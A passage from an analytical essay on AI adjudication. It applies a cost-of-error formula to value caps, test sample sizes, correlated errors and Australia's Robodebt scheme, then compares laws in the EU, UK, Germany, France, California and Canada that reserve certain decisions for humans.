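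The formula treats every error as if it sent the whole sum to the wrong side. Many errors are smaller, such as an award of $6,000 where $8,000 was due. If a typical error misplaces half the sum, the harm factor halves and the cap doubles to $70,000.

It also assumes that error rates are the same for cases of every size. Posner expected parties to spend more on litigation as the stakes rise, which makes errors less likely, and concluded that total error costs might even be lower in big cases than in small ones. But extra spending can do little to reduce errors when an AI adjudicator reads a fixed set of documents, whereas parties at a human hearing can pay for witnesses and experts. If humans erred in only 6 percent of cases above $20,000 while the machine stayed at 12 percent, the cap would drop to about $23,300.

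Human approval changes both the cost difference and the error-rate difference used to calculate the cap. Suppose a reviewer costs $500 per case and catches enough mistakes to lower the machine's error rate from 12 to 10 percent. The review is then worth its cost only above $25,000, and a full human decision only above $45,000. The institution would therefore need two thresholds, with the machine deciding alone below $25,000 and drafting for a reviewer between the two. If the reviewer approves everything without catching any mistakes, the $500 is wasted, and a full human decision becomes a better choice than the machine with review above $22,500.

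### When the machine is as accurate as a human

The cap rises as the gap between the error rates shrinks, and is $140,000 at a gap of one percentage point. If the machine errs no more often than humans, the formula gives no cap, because the machine saves money without increasing the error rate.

If the machine is more accurate than human adjudicators, expected error costs become a reason against a cap. With a machine error rate of 5 percent and a human rate of 8 percent, giving a $100,000 case to the machine saves $1,400 in direct costs and $3,000 in expected error costs. In a $1,000 case, the saving in expected error costs is only $30. On these figures, a cap would keep the machine from deciding the cases where it saves the most. So an institution whose machine matches its human adjudicators in tests needs another reason for a cap, such as doubt about the tests, the risk of one fault affecting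 many cases, or an objection to machine judgment unrelated to accuracy.

Equal error rates don't always mean equal harm, though. Kaplow (2024) argued that a rule such as minimising the number of errors cannot by itself settle how much to spend on accuracy, because errors are not interchangeable. Suppose a benefits agency's officials wrongly refuse 4 percent of claims and wrongly pay another 4 percent, while its machine wrongly refuses 6 percent and wrongly pays 2. Both err in 8 percent of cases, so an agency that reports only the overall error rate would see no difference between them. But if each dollar wrongly refused does three dollars of harm and each dollar wrongly paid does one, the machine's errors do four cents more harm per dollar at stake, and the cap is again $35,000.

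### How many test cases a high cap needs

An institution can only estimate its machine's true error rate from the mistakes the machine makes in a test. If the machine gets 24 of 300 test cases wrong, the measured rate is 8 percent, the same as the human rate, but another 300 cases might have produced 18 mistakes or 30.

A cautious institution can put the upper end of the plausible range into the formula. The standard error, which measures how much a result varies from sample to sample, is the square root of 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 300, or about 1.6 percentage points. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper 95 percent bound of about 10.6 percent. If the institution repeated the test many times, a bound calculated this way would fall below the true rate only about one time in twenty. The machine might therefore be up to 2.6 points worse than a human, and dividing $1,400 by that gap gives a cap near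 $54,000. More test cases narrow the gap:

| Test cases, 8% wrong | Upper bound on the error rate | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10.6% | about $54,000 |
| 3,000 | 8.8% | about $172,000 |
| 30,000 | 8.3% | about $543,000 |

Ten times as many cases raise the cap only about threefold, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample.

These figures rest on a one-sided normal approximation, which is reasonable with 24 errors but poor with two or three. They also assume that the institution knows the human error rate exactly, and few do. If the 8 percent for humans also came from 300 separate cases, allowing for uncertainty in both rates would lower the first cap to about $38,000. In the original example, where the machine was wrong in 12 percent of 300 cases and the human rate is known, the same allowance for uncertainty lowers the cap from $35,000 to about $19,800.

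Posner's framework does not strictly require using the upper bound. An institution that cared only about average cost would use its best estimate, 8 percent, and set no cap, since the true rate is about as likely to be lower as higher. The better argument for caution is that an error in the estimate affects every case the machine decides. If the true rate is 10.6 percent, the extra errors will not average out over later cases.

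If finding the right answer to a test case costs as much as a human decision, testing 300 cases costs $450,000 and testing 3,000 costs $4.5 million. At a saving of $1,400 per case, the larger test recovers its cost after about 3,200 live decisions. A national agency could afford that, but a small arbitration provider perhaps could not. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, similarly argues for auditing whole systems because one evaluation can serve for many decisions. Caputo also proposes requiring an agency to go through a new legal process when a change to a model amounts to a change in the rule it applies. A cap needs a comparable condition, because an error rate measured on an earlier model may be wrong for the one in use.

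### Correlated error and total exposure

Suppose the machine decides 40,000 cases a year, worth an average of $2,000 each. Every case is far below a $35,000 cap, but the total exposure is $80 million. If a single fault, such as a misread clause in a standard contract, causes wrong decisions in 5 percent of the cases, it leaves $4 million with the wrong parties.

Human adjudicators who each made unrelated mistakes in 5 percent of cases would misplace about as much money, but their mistakes would fall on both landlords and tenants. If the misread clause favoured landlords every time, tenants would lose the whole $4 million, and landlords would have a reason to file more claims. A shared fault also makes the size of the loss much harder to predict. With unrelated mistakes, the yearly total would almost always be between $3.8 million and $4.2 million, whereas a shared fault might affect no cases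 for years and then affect half of them.

By Posner's measure, the machine could still be the better choice. It saves $1,400 a case, or $56 million over the year, against $4 million in misplaced awards. That is a reason not to bring the humans back after every fault. However, the institution and the taxpayer keep most of the saving, while 2,000 people each lose $2,000. This outcome is fair to them only if the institution finds the fault and pays them back.

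This is the main reason for a second cap, on total exposure. An institution can set it by dividing the amount it could repay by the largest share of cases that one fault could plausibly affect. With $2 million in reserve and a share of 5 percent, the machine could decide 20,000 cases, worth $40 million in total, before someone had to check the results. If the fault could lie in a rule that the machine applies to every case, the share is 100 percent and the limit drops to $2 million, or 1,000 cases.

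The period a value cap covers matters as much as its amount. A yearly cap does little if faults take four years to find, because it resets each January. The cap should cover all decisions made since the last independent check.

One advantage of correlated error is that once someone has identified the fault, the institution can search its records for every case it affected and correct them together. This is rarely possible with the scattered mistakes of many people.

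### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest real case of small individual sums adding up to a large failure. It used no modern AI, and its central calculation was a division. The Department of Human Services started it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010–11.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains how software checked the earnings that welfare recipients reported. Recipients reported every fortnight, but the tax office held only a yearly figure. The software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with each report. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they could not.

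A student might earn $13,000 in the first half of the year, then stop working and claim benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the year, the earnings come to $500 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden $500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Someone on a steady salary all year would have seen no such error. Peter Whiteford, who examined averaging for the official inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that it was unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours, and particularly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

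The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in July 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, produced inaccurate results and did not comply with social security law. Testing the software against its specification would have found no error, because the fault was in the specification.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It claimed an average of roughly A$4,100 from each person and collected roughly A$2,000 from each who paid. A value cap of $35,000, or even $11,700, would not have blocked the typical debt.

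A limit on total exposure could have helped. At $4,100 a person, a limit of $50 million would have stopped the scheme after about 12,000 people. But it would have worked only if someone independent had then reviewed the results using accurate information, and the scheme's history makes that doubtful. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet's budget committee in 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal problem. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, and that April the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that it complied with the law. The scheme then resumed and ran until late 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful.

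The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four others of corrupt conduct. The scheme had a pause and an outside review, but neither corrected the fault. A rule that ends the machine's authority at a fixed total is more useful if the reviewer can recalculate a sample of cases without relying on the agency's account.

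The government eventually dropped all the debts based on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected. An early settlement added $112 million, but evidence from the Royal Commission led to a further claim. On June 23, 2026, Beach (2026) approved a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It totals $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia (2025). SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered to claim, so the average compensation is about $3,800 each.

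The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to about that sum, so the total probably includes debts that the government cancelled without collecting.

These figures also suggest a harm factor of about 1.6 in this case, because the new compensation equals about 63 cents for every dollar wrongly collected, on top of the dollar itself. The estimate is crude because the settlement also covered allegations of misconduct by ministers and officials, and some people suffered from demands they never paid. Even so, a harm factor of 1 looks too low for debts claimed from people on welfare.

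### Parties who exploit a shared weakness

An AI adjudicator may also have a fault that affects many cases, such as giving too much weight to a certain kind of document or phrasing. A party who discovers the fault can exploit it in every later case. A person with one claim in a lifetime is unlikely to find it, but a lender or insurer with thousands of cases can compare its submissions with the results and keep whatever seems to work, even without meaning to manipulate anything.

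Posner expects higher spending to lead to fewer errors, but this depends on the parties spending their money on establishing the facts. Spending it on finding out what influences the AI's decisions leads to more errors. A party can also learn a human judge's habits, but the next case will often go to a different judge.

Manipulation undermines the cap calculation because the institution measures the error rate on past cases, whose parties had never dealt with the AI adjudicator. In the example of 40,000 cases, a fault that affected 5 percent in testing might affect 15 percent once frequent users learn to trigger it, which would raise the misplaced sum from $4 million to $12 million. A low value cap offers little protection against a party that can exploit the fault repeatedly in small claims. The institution can reduce the damage by applying the exposure limit to each frequent user as well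 as to the whole system, and by repeating its accuracy tests on recent filings.

### What the formula leaves out

The harm factor puts a monetary value on every kind of harm, but for some harms any figure is arbitrary. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*) and found that it had traumatised people who might not have owed anything. According to The New Daily, some went without food or took their own lives. Posner's method requires only that someone could in principle put a price on the consequences of an error. An institution that can't do so with any confidence should exclude that type of case rather than hide the difficulty in a multiplier.

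In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court distinguished disability benefits from welfare payments. It had already required a hearing before the government stopped welfare payments, in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), because recipients might have nothing else to live on. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court thought a mistaken interruption would usually do less damage. Two people can therefore lose the same monthly sum and suffer very different harm. The Court acknowledged that Eldridge might have suffered damage that back payments could not repair, but it still judged the procedure by the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

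An average error rate can also hide a group for whom the machine works badly. Suppose humans err in 8 percent of cases for everyone, while the machine errs in 7 percent of cases for nine-tenths of the population and in 17 percent for the rest, perhaps people who write in a second language. The machine's overall rate is also 8 percent, so the formula gives no cap. For the smaller group alone, the gap is nine points and the cap is about $15,600. Robodebt's errors also fell unevenly, on people with irregular earnings.

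A separate cap for each group would be awkward to justify and might be unlawful. Applying the lowest cap to everyone is simpler, but it denies the larger group a procedure that is cheaper and slightly more accurate for them. Correcting the fault is better than either, but the institution can do that only if it measures error rates by group.

Appeals reduce the harm from errors, so they should raise the cap, but only to the extent that people use them. Suppose half of those who wrongly lose appeal, all of their appeals succeed, and each costs $3,000. The machine's extra error rate after appeals falls from four percentage points to two, and the additional appeals reduce the saving per case by $60. The cap then rises from $35,000 to $67,000. If only 5 percent appeal, the cap rises to just $36,700. Under Robodebt, people could contest a debt before and after the department demanded payment, yet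 the government still collected money from 88 percent of those it wrongly pursued.

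## Decisions that the law reserves for humans

Legislatures have reserved some decisions for humans, regardless of the sum at stake or the machine's accuracy, so an institution does not always choose which decisions to keep from a machine. They define these decisions by their effect on a person, the function of the AI system, the discretion involved or the subject of the case. Some newer rules depend on the result instead, and let a machine approve an application but not refuse it.

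### By effect on the person: Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs how organisations handle information about people. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing benefit meets this test, and so does an order to pay a debt, even one of €50, because any legal effect is enough.

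The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rule is stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. An organisation may base an automated decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents or a law that serves a substantial public interest allows it, and safeguards are required in both cases.

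A legislature can therefore lift the reservation with an ordinary statute. Latvia's automated debt rulings presumably rely on this exception, with the debtor's chance to object as one of the safeguards. The contract exception is less useful to a private arbitration provider, because the provider would have to show that automation is necessary even though human arbitrators do the same work.

Article 22 also protects only human beings, so two construction companies that let a machine decide their dispute have no rights under it. It covers machine-made decisions but not machine-assisted ones, so its scope depends heavily on when a human's approval of a machine's advice counts as the human's own decision.

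Lawyers have also disagreed about whether Article 22 is a right that a person has to invoke or a prohibition that binds the organisation from the start. Under the first reading, a benefits agency could automate refusals until someone objected. In *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, a lecture he gave as head of civil justice in England and Wales, Vos (2024) took a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice to indicate that Article 22 may be a prohibition.

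### The United Kingdom's replacement

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought them into force on February 5, 2026.

The new articles reverse the previous default by permitting automated decisions with safeguards unless sensitive data is involved, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) explains. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), as amended, requires the organisation to tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

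Suppose an organisation that settles disputes over tenancy deposits wants software to decide them alone. In the EU, this use would have to meet one of the three exceptions. In the UK, Article 22's successor requires only the safeguards. But if a tenant explains that a wheelchair scraped the walls, the decision may rest partly on health data. The software may then decide alone only with explicit consent to the use of all the personal data involved, or where a contract or the law provides a basis and a substantial public interest justifies using the data. The organisation can't tell from the type of dispute which cases will contain such data, so it has to check each file.

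The UK text defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". With Parliament's approval, ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, and so change which decisions the law reserves for humans without a new Act.

### By function: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems by purpose, and its list of "high-risk" uses includes helping judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. The list also includes similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which covers arbitration and other procedures outside the courts. According to Recital 61 in the Act's preamble, the uses in dispute resolution are high-risk only when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. A system like the AAA's AI Arbitrator would therefore probably be high-risk in the EU if its award were binding, but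 perhaps not if the award were advisory.

High-risk systems remain lawful, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say they must meet requirements meant to ensure that they perform accurately and that their risks have been assessed and reduced. One requirement is human oversight, which means that people must be able to monitor and override the system, but not that a person must make the decision.

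The Act comes closest to such a rule in Recital 61, which allows AI to support judges but adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides the interpretation of an EU law but creates no obligation by itself, and no article of the Act repeats the sentence. Anyone challenging a fully automated judgment would therefore need another basis, such as Article 22 or a national constitution. The list of high-risk uses doesn't clearly cover such a judgment either, because it refers to systems that "assist" a judicial authority. Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, thought this wording might cover only systems that advise judges, though he would find it surprising if it left out the decisions themselves.

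Several limits common in AI adjudication don't affect whether a system is classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of worked examples, classifies a system that drafts small-claims decisions as high-risk, even though it handles only disputes below a certain value. The same example covers payment orders for uncontested debts. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification either, because the draft guidelines base it on the system's intended purpose.

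Under the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system can fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk and does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or improving something a human has already finished. In the European Commission's examples, software that sorts incoming claims into contract and inheritance cases is outside the class, unless it also recommends whether a claim is admissible. Software that assigns cases to judges by workload is also outside the class, but that may change if it assesses whether the court has jurisdiction. If an institution uses AI to decide which cases a human should hear, that sorting system may therefore be high-risk too.

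None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments, moved the date for this class to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if unchanged. A court could therefore introduce a drafting system in November 2027 and run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the duties applied, and a private arbitration body could run one unchanged indefinitely without having to comply.

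Human rights law may reserve more decisions for humans than the AI Act does. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal". In his 2025 speech, Vos concluded that an AI probably does not qualify as one, though he could see both sides. If courts agreed with him, a statute that authorised automated judgments would satisfy Article 22 but might still breach the Convention, at least if the loser could not take the case to a human judge.

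### By discretion: Germany's section 35a

The scholarly article *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* points out that the Act does not directly address what legal basis an agency needs for automated decisions, or whether an agency may use AI for decisions that involve discretion. Germany has a rule on both points.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in effect since January 2017, lets an agency fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits automation for that kind of decision and the official has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. In German law, an official has discretion when choosing what to do once the facts are established, as when a statute provides that an agency "may" close a restaurant that breaks hygiene rules, and a margin of judgement when deciding whether a broad legal term fits the facts, as when an examiner decides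 whether an essay is good enough to pass.

Vehicle registration illustrates how section 35a works. An owner who has proof of insurance and the other required documents is entitled to registration, so the official has no discretion, and German road traffic law permits full automation. If the statute instead let the official refuse a registration for any good reason, section 35a would rule out a fully automated decision.

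The test makes sense for conventional software, which can apply a fixed rule but can't weigh reasons that its programmers did not foresee. A modern language model is most useful in the cases that section 35a excludes. The test also doesn't depend on how much a decision matters. In Germany, the authority must revoke the licence of a driver who accumulates eight penalty points. Section 35a would allow a machine to make that decision if a statute permitted it, but would reserve for a human a discretionary decision to let someone pay a €30 fee a month late.

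In the land permit case, Estonia's Supreme Court was more permissive about discretion but required a human for unusual cases. German tax law, which has its own procedural code, also works case by case. Tax offices may assess a return automatically unless there is a reason for an official to look at it, and taxpayers can create that reason by writing in a designated free-text field. This helps with the problem in the Estonian case, because the person who knows what is unusual about a case can point it out.

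### By subject: France's rule on assessing behaviour

France has restricted automated decisions since its 1978 data protection law, which Vos described as the apparent "prescient origin" of the GDPR's Article 22. The law's current Article 47 contains a general rule much like Article 22, but begins with a stricter one for courts, under which no judicial decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality.

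The important difference is that the rule for courts omits the word "solely". A human who considers a machine's output and then decides has complied with the general rule, but a court may not base its decision on the output at all. For example, a judge deciding whether to release a prisoner early could not rely on a software-generated score of the prisoner's impulsiveness, even as one factor among several. By contrast, Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges may consider a computer-generated risk score at sentencing as long as the score is not decisive.

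The French rule has no exception for consent or for a statute that authorises particular software, but its scope is narrow. Suppose a court uses AI to establish whether a builder finished a roof late. The judgment may assess the builder's behaviour, but the software doesn't evaluate personality, so only the general rule applies. Software that calculates compensation is even further from what the French rule prohibits. A speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) in England quotes French academics who recommended, in a report from Le Club des Juristes, considering algorithms for "compensation litigation, such as personal injury compensation".

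France has a separate rule for private dispute resolution. Online arbitration, mediation and conciliation services may not rely solely on algorithmic or automated processing of personal data. If they use such processing at all, they must tell the parties and get their express consent. A French online arbitration service therefore can't remove the human even if the parties consent, whereas the GDPR might allow it to.

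The general rule in Article 47 also treats a first decision differently from a review. French agencies may automate some individual decisions if they disclose the automation and can explain in detail how the algorithm worked. But if someone challenges the decision within the agency, the agency cannot rely solely on automation to answer.

### Rules that let a machine grant but not refuse

All these rules treat favourable and unfavourable decisions alike. The AI Act's high-risk class for public benefits does too. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, it covers systems that determine whether authorities should grant, deny, reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit. A one-way rule, by contrast, reserves only unfavourable decisions for humans.

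California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves some health insurance decisions for humans. Insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before paying for it. Under the law, software used for this check may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances. Without the words "delay" and "modify", an insurer could let software leave a request unanswered, or approve six sessions of physiotherapy when the doctor asked for twelve. The law doesn't reserve refusals on other grounds for humans, such as when a policy excludes dental care.

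Canada's immigration department follows a similar rule for visitor visas. Since January 2022, it has used software to sort all applications made from outside the country. The software can approve a routine applicant's eligibility, which includes being likely to leave at the end of their stay. An officer then checks whether anything else bars the applicant, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. The software does not refuse applications or recommend refusal, and officers assess the eligibility of everyone it does not approve.

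The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who find jobs through apps, such as drivers and couriers. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision of "equivalent detriment". An app may still open an account automatically. The worker is also entitled to written reasons and can ask for a review. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Deciding what counts as equivalent will be hard. For example, a courier whose account stays open but who gets no more deliveries loses the same income as one whose account the platform closes.

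Developers can also adopt such a rule voluntarily. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) presents a model for deciding who should receive humanitarian aid first when there is not enough for everyone. The system "may build a queue for human review" but "may not reject anyone on its own". It also does not grant aid, since a person can veto its ranking and set the weight of each criterion. The rule is untested in practice because Nowak has trained the model only on simulated data. The AI Act's benefits class would cover an aid organisation's system only if the organisation acted for a public authority, but Nowak builds the Act's obligations into the design anyway.

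### What one-way rules protect and what they leave

The case for a one-way rule is that a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful grant. A patient denied an operation may suffer permanently, while an insurer that pays for an unnecessary one loses only money. The rule also reduces wrongful refusals, because most deserving applicants never reach the stage where anyone could refuse them.

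Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit and 700 are entitled to it. Officials working alone get a tenth of cases wrong in each direction. Then the institution adds a machine that approves 600 applications, 30 of them wrongly, and leaves the other 400 to the officials:

| Procedure | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide everything | 70 | 30 | 100 |
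| Machine approves first, officials as accurate as before | 13 | 57 | 70 |
| Machine approves first, officials wrongly refuse three times as often | 39 | 57 | 96 |

Wrongful refusals fall even if officials become much harsher, but wrongful grants nearly double. The machine makes some wrongful grants, and officials still make most of the ones they made before, because they still decide most of the undeserving applications. The one-way rule is clearly better in both versions if a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful grant. If the two do equal harm, its advantage almost disappears once officials become harsher.

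Wrongful grants are also harder to find than wrongful denials, because the people who receive them have no reason to appeal. If the institution finds the mistake years later, it may demand the money back from people who have already spent it, as in Robodebt. A one-way rule therefore needs regular checks on a random sample of approvals, and a limit on how far back the institution can reclaim money from people who were honest.

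### Delay and pressure to refuse

Applicants whom the machine does not approve have to wait for a human. Their wait should be shorter than before because officials have fewer cases, but it may grow if the institution cuts staff in proportion, because the remaining cases are harder. If a routine application takes one hour and a difficult one takes two, the 1,000 applications used to need 1,400 hours of work, and the 400 difficult ones still need 800. If the institution cuts staff by 60 percent because the machine handles 60 percent of applications, only 560 hours of staff time remain, and 120 difficult cases join a backlog in every round. A visa approved in November is no better than a refusal for a student whose course starts in September. California's ban on delay addresses this danger directly, but a ban on automated refusals alone does not.

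The officials may also start to treat the machine's failure to approve an application as a reason to refuse it. In the example, 70 percent of all applicants are entitled to the benefit, but only about a third of those in the officials' pile are. Officials can reasonably expect a larger share of weak applications than before, but they would be wrong to count the same weakness twice, once when they read the file and again because the machine held it back. The machine may have held it back for a reason unrelated to merit, such as an unusual job or a badly scanned payslip, and applicants in that position most need a fresh look.

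An institution can reduce this pressure by also sending officials some applications that the machine would have approved, without marking them. Officials then can't tell from receiving a case how the machine assessed it. This reduces the saving, but it also shows how often humans would refuse applications that the machine approves.

### Two-party disputes and fixed budgets

A one-way rule makes sense only if a favourable decision hurts nobody in particular. That is roughly true when the other side is a state or a large insurer, which can spread the cost of mistakes over many people, but not in a dispute between two parties such as a tenant and a landlord. If a machine may award the tenant $900 but not refuse the claim, it can never decide in the landlord's favour. Reversing the rule would put the tenant at the same disadvantage. If the right award is $500, each side partly wins and partly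 loses, so the machine has no clearly favourable decision to make.

A legislature can still decide that one side needs more protection. It could let a machine dismiss a lender's claim against a consumer but require a human to uphold it. The automated debt procedures in Estonia and Latvia do the reverse. Debtors can object, but this helps only those who open their post and understand it.

The same difficulty arises when many applicants compete for a fixed amount. If there is money for 1,000 households and 3,000 apply, a system that ranks a household 2,500th has in effect refused it, but there is no formal refusal to review. Togo's Novissi programme used phone data to rank households and aimed to reach the poorest 29 percent. Nowak reports that it missed 53 percent of eligible households in its rural evaluation. The geographic methods available to the government would have missed 55 to 67 percent.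 For a ban on automated rejection to have much effect under a fixed budget, a human has to review households below the cut-off as well as those at the top of the queue.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What is reserved | Trigger | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions about individuals, in either direction | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Contract, authorising law, explicit consent; narrower for sensitive data |
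| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Mainly significant decisions that use sensitive data | No meaningful human involvement | Explicit consent, or a contract or law plus substantial public interest; other decisions need only safeguards |
| EU AI Act, justice class | Nothing in the binding text; a recital keeps the final decision human | System helps a court, or a similar body, apply law to facts | Minor procedural or preparatory tasks; duties start December 2, 2027 |
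| Germany, section 35a | Administrative decisions with discretion or a margin of judgement | Fully automated decision | None within the section; separate rules for tax |
| France, Article 47, rule for courts | Judicial decisions that assess a person's behaviour | Any reliance on automated evaluation of personality | None |
| California, SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care | Medical necessity is at least part of the reason | Refusals on other grounds |
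| Canada, visitor visas | Refusals and the final decision | Software does not find the applicant eligible, or an officer finds another bar | Software may find routine applicants eligible |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or ending an account or contract | Any such decision, or one of equivalent detriment | None for these decisions |
| AllotNet (voluntary) | Rejecting anyone for aid | System ranks applicants for a limited budget | System may build a queue for human review |

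## Arguments for reserving a decision even when the machine is accurate

If a machine makes no more mistakes than a human judge, the cost formula gives no value cap. Anyone who still wants a human to decide needs a reason other than accuracy. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) concluded that no reason supports a general right to a human decision.

In some fields, it is generous to assume that a machine is as accurate as a judge. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes laboratory studies in which people sometimes matched algorithms at prediction and sometimes did worse. It also describes a comparison in which a bail tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions of judges working alone. Accuracy is also an incomplete standard, because one judge may impose four years in prison where another would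 have imposed five, without either necessarily making a mistake. The assumption here is only that the machine gets the facts right and stays within the law as often as a judge does.

### Finality

People can go to court to challenge almost any decision about them, such as a pension that a government set using AI. The court's final decision is their last chance to contest the result (Vos, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*). Parliament could change the law, but it is unlikely to do so to reverse an ordinary ruling on injury damages (Vos, 2025, *What a difference a year makes*). Because an error at this stage has no remedy, Vos concludes that a human should make the decision unless the parties have knowingly agreed otherwise.

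Vos's conclusion does not follow from finality alone. A human judge's last error is just as final as a machine's, so finality is a reason to prefer whichever makes fewer mistakes, and here they make equally many. Vos also needs the premise that courts protect people from the state and should therefore stay under human control, which makes the argument more about power than about errors.

The best reply to the argument from finality is to keep an appeal to a human judge. Vos anticipates this reply and accepts that if a human judge remains available, many people will ask why a machine should not make routine decisions first. The argument would then justify reserving only the last stage of a case for humans.

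Appeals to human judges do not automatically reduce errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* imagines wealthy parents who appeal against their children's low but correct grades and win undeserved increases from fallible reviewers. Suppose a machine gets 80 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and the appeal judges, who decide every case afresh, have the same 8 percent error rate. If 30 percent of losers appeal regardless of merit, the judges correct about 22 mistakes and wrongly overturn about 22 correct decisions, so the total stays at 80. If losers appeal against half of the wrong decisions and a tenth of the right ones, the total falls to about 51. An appeal system of this kind improves accuracy only if people with good cases appeal at a higher rate than people with bad ones.

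### Discretion and mercy

Many legal questions have more than one right answer. Judges have discretion, for example, over sentences and over whether to excuse a party who broke a procedural rule. According to Vos, people value the empathy and mercy that a judge can bring to such choices, and a machine can only imitate them. Tests of accuracy can't show that a machine chooses well here, because there is no single right answer to compare its choice with. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be put into numbers, which changes the decision itself. A system that sentences people by age and criminal record leaves out other facts that bear on what a person deserves.

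Vos used to say that people would never accept machines making emotional or empathetic decisions about their lives. He now accepts that some might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a decision about child custody or the end of a life. A mother who fears a judge's views on how mothers should behave might well prefer a machine. But the father may want a human judge, and the court can't satisfy both parents.

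Research on real judges also makes their discretion look less attractive. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner (not the Posner of the cost framework) and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The model applied precedent regardless of sympathy, which was legally irrelevant but did influence the judges. A defendant hoping for mercy would therefore do better with human judges, but only if his lawyers made him seem likeable.

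Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, and compared 21 magistrates. The same magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76 percent of the time, while different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55 percent of the time. Two magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger, so a young defendant's freedom could depend on which magistrate heard the case.

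The same study gives a reason to keep humans involved. Depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 percent of decisions did not fit any good simple model of how that magistrate usually decided. In every case the researchers sampled and checked against the records, they found an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the court's data left out. A system working from the data alone would have missed those details. Manchanda and colleagues do not propose replacing judges, and say people will always need a human to turn to when an algorithm gets a case wrong.

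Huq's more basic objection is that mercy is a poor foundation for a right, because by definition nobody is entitled to it. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a prisoner with no right to early release can still have a right to ask someone who is able to grant it.

### Someone to answer for the use of force

Police officers or bailiffs may use force to carry out a court judgment. One argument for reserving such judgments for humans is that whoever orders force must be answerable for it, which means giving reasons in public, facing correction and risking the loss of office. A machine can give reasons, but it cannot meet the last requirement because it holds no office.

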